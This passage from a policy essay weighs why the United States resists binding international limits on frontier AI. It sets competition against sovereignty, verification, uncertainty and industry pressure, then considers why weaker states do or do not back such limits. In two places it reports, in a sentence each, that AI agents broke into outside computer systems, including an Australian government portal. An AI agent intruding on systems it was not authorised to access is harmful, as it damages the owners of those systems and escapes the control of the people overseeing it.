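| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | No | None | Endorsed |
| Pax Silica statement on AI policy, June 2026 | No | None | Sponsored |
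| Treaty talks on autonomous weapons, 2026 | The treaty would be | Undecided | Opposed |

If binding force and delegation were decisive, the United States would have accepted the Paris declaration and the panel. The change of president explains more of the pattern than the form of the texts does. The sovereignty cost of a resolution on autonomous weapons was the same in 2025 as in 2024, yet the American vote changed. A new government may sincerely see a higher cost in the same text, but that belief would need explaining, and the two governments also disagreed about whether AI should be limited at all.

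Sovereignty's role is harder to judge for binding limits on frontier AI because no government has had to choose between the same compute cap as a pledge and as a treaty. A rough test is whether a government has capped compute at home, since one that wanted a cap and objected only to foreign control could do so. The United States has not, and Kratsios told the Security Council that he saw no reason to pause development. A government might also decline to impose a cap at home because its rival would not be bound, but its motive would then be competition rather than sovereignty.

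#### The race for advantage

This explanation predicts that a government will treat its own freedom and its rival's differently, and the United States did so within a single week in November. On 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. On 19 November Trump rejected anything that would control or stifle AI. None of the other four explanations would predict that combination. Restricting what data centres in other countries may rent out is also an odd policy for a government whose main concern is that nations decide for themselves.

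Bessent's remarks about the understanding on human control fit the pattern too. He said that it had nothing to do with the competition between the United States and China, and that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On his account, Washington was willing to make a promise where doing so did not affect that competition.

McBride and Thierer give the reasoning behind such a policy. They argue that it would be foolish for the United States to agree to formally binding constraints because other nations would use the opportunity to catch up or move ahead. They also worry that foreigners might press Americans to give up some of their free-speech protections, which is a true sovereignty cost, but they spend much more of the article on keeping the American lead.

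This explanation fits China's conduct less well. A state that is behind in AI should want limits on the leader, but China has not proposed a cap on training. It has called for open cooperation and an end to exclusive groups, which would help it catch up. This suggests that both governments care more about having the technology than about denying it to each other.

Competition also doesn't explain why a leader would refuse to freeze a race that it is winning "by a lot". Coe and Vaynman's argument implies that it should prefer to keep its advantage without having to keep racing. One possible explanation is that Trump expects whoever first reaches some level of AI to win everything, so a freeze today would give up that prize and preserve only a temporary lead. If so, American interest in limits should rise if China draws level, or if the leaders stop believing in a prize. Anton Leicht, in *The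 Early Death of International AI Governance*, describes a similar pattern in the naval treaty of 1922, which the powers signed only when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need of more ships.

#### Doubts about verification

Checking compliance with a strict limit on frontier AI would be intrusive. Leicht expects it to require giving outsiders access to secret model weights, the numbers produced in training, or at least to the institutions that guard them. McBride and Thierer think monitors would need access to models, data and private code, and that governments and companies would almost certainly refuse.

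The record doesn't show that difficulty in checking compliance is what stops governments now. The promise on human control of military decisions may be the hardest of all to check, since software can remove the human from a decision without any visible change. Trump and Xi made it anyway, perhaps because they gave up little by doing so. A limit on very large training runs would be easier to monitor, because the data centres are big, but Washington has rejected new global constraints without discussing how to check them. Kratsios did not mention cheating or inspection in New Delhi, whereas Reagan's negotiators asked for more inspectors when they distrusted Moscow.

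If both governments came to want a limit, verification would probably become the main problem. Bessent's plan to discuss shared ways of testing advanced systems would be a small step towards solving it.

#### Uncertainty about the technology

Leicht thinks governments disagree so much about how important AI will be, and change their minds so often, that any bargain would fall apart before they could sign it. His example is the AI Act, which officials began as a technical law on a minor subject. When AI became politically important, ministers reopened settled questions and the Act almost failed.

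That explains why negotiations are slow, but it doesn't explain the American refusals well. An unsure government would normally want more information, but the United States voted against the members of a panel whose job is to provide it. Trump did not sound unsure in Shenzhen either, where he called AI "almost completely good".

European legislators faced the same uncertainty and wrote binding rules, but they let the Commission change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law. On autonomous weapons, a decade of expert talks has not brought the main opponents of a treaty closer to accepting one.

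One sign of learning is that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up the incident channel after a summer in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. Leicht recommends preparing for roughly this kind of narrow reaction to events.

#### Industry pressure

At the Security Council meeting where Kratsios rejected global governance, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged international cooperation and said that no single actor should dominate AI. The US government did not move towards their position, as it would have if it simply followed its leading developers. It also restricted chip sales that American manufacturers wanted to make.

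An executive who urges cooperation may still oppose a binding cap, and he can safely recommend what he expects governments to refuse. Other firms stand to gain from the export programme that Kratsios promoted in New Delhi, which offers American companies new customers and public financing. Kratsios boasted that the four largest would spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure during the year. Business influence therefore probably helps explain why the administration prefers voluntary measures at home. It explains much less well why the administration leaves American developers free but restricts Chinese buyers, since that combination hurts some of the richest firms in the industry.

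Competition explains more of the American record on frontier AI than any other factor, though sovereignty costs help explain the record on weapons and intelligence. The two also reinforce each other, because a government that expects to win will see an outside regulator mainly as a way for the losers to hold it back.

### States without frontier AI

Some supporters of limits on AI cite sovereignty as a reason to accept them. They argue that a state without frontier AI loses more control if nobody limits the technology, because governments or companies with far better systems could break into its networks, manipulate its politics or dictate terms to it. A state that joins a treaty agrees to give up some legal freedom, but a foreign government or company with an overwhelming advantage could, without the state's consent, take away its ability to govern.

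Avoiding this second loss belongs among the benefits of signing in the net-benefit comparison. The loss is not strictly a sovereignty cost, since no agreement imposes it. Suppose Norland has no AI industry and would lose 50 units of control if a stronger power could override its decisions. It puts the chance of that at 20 per cent without treaty limits and 10 per cent with them, so a treaty reduces its expected loss by 5 units. Foreign inspection would take away only 2 units, because Norland has few data centres to visit. The leading state would also lose 50 units if it could be overridden, but it thinks a treaty would lower the chance only from 4 per cent to 2, which reduces its expected loss by 1 unit. Inspection would take away 8 units, because the leader has most of the data centres. Norland signs and the leader refuses, although both value their independence equally.

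If the sovereignty argument is right, weaker states should want binding limits more than strong ones do. This has mostly been true of autonomous weapons, where large majorities have supported limits despite resistance from the United States, Russia and Israel. Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada told the APEC meeting in Shenzhen that the lack of global AI governance posed an "enormous risk" and that international frameworks were overdue.

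On frontier AI, however, weaker states have seldom acted as the argument predicts. Many of them endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is about access to AI, and 35 economies signed the statement against strict regulation. Leicht suggests that governments of middle powers care less and know less about AI than Washington and Beijing do, and that they fear losing access to American chips and models if they annoy the United States. A state that dares not support a treaty because of its supplier has already lost some control, which is the problem that limits are meant to solve.

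Weaker states could also object to the limits themselves. A cap that froze AI at today's level would keep today's leaders ahead. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because it let five states keep their nuclear weapons, and a government that remembers this might prefer to catch up. If the United States and China alone ran the agreement, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, smaller members would escape the risk of domination by one power but come under the formal supervision of two.

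Brookings researchers think full AI independence is infeasible for most countries and recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government maps its dependencies, buys from several suppliers and insists on common standards. This would reduce the leverage any one supplier has over a country, but it offers less protection from systems the country never bought. Daily Sabah reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into an Australian government portal. Australia has no treaty that admits foreign AI inspectors to its government's computers, but the lack of one did not keep a foreign company's software out.
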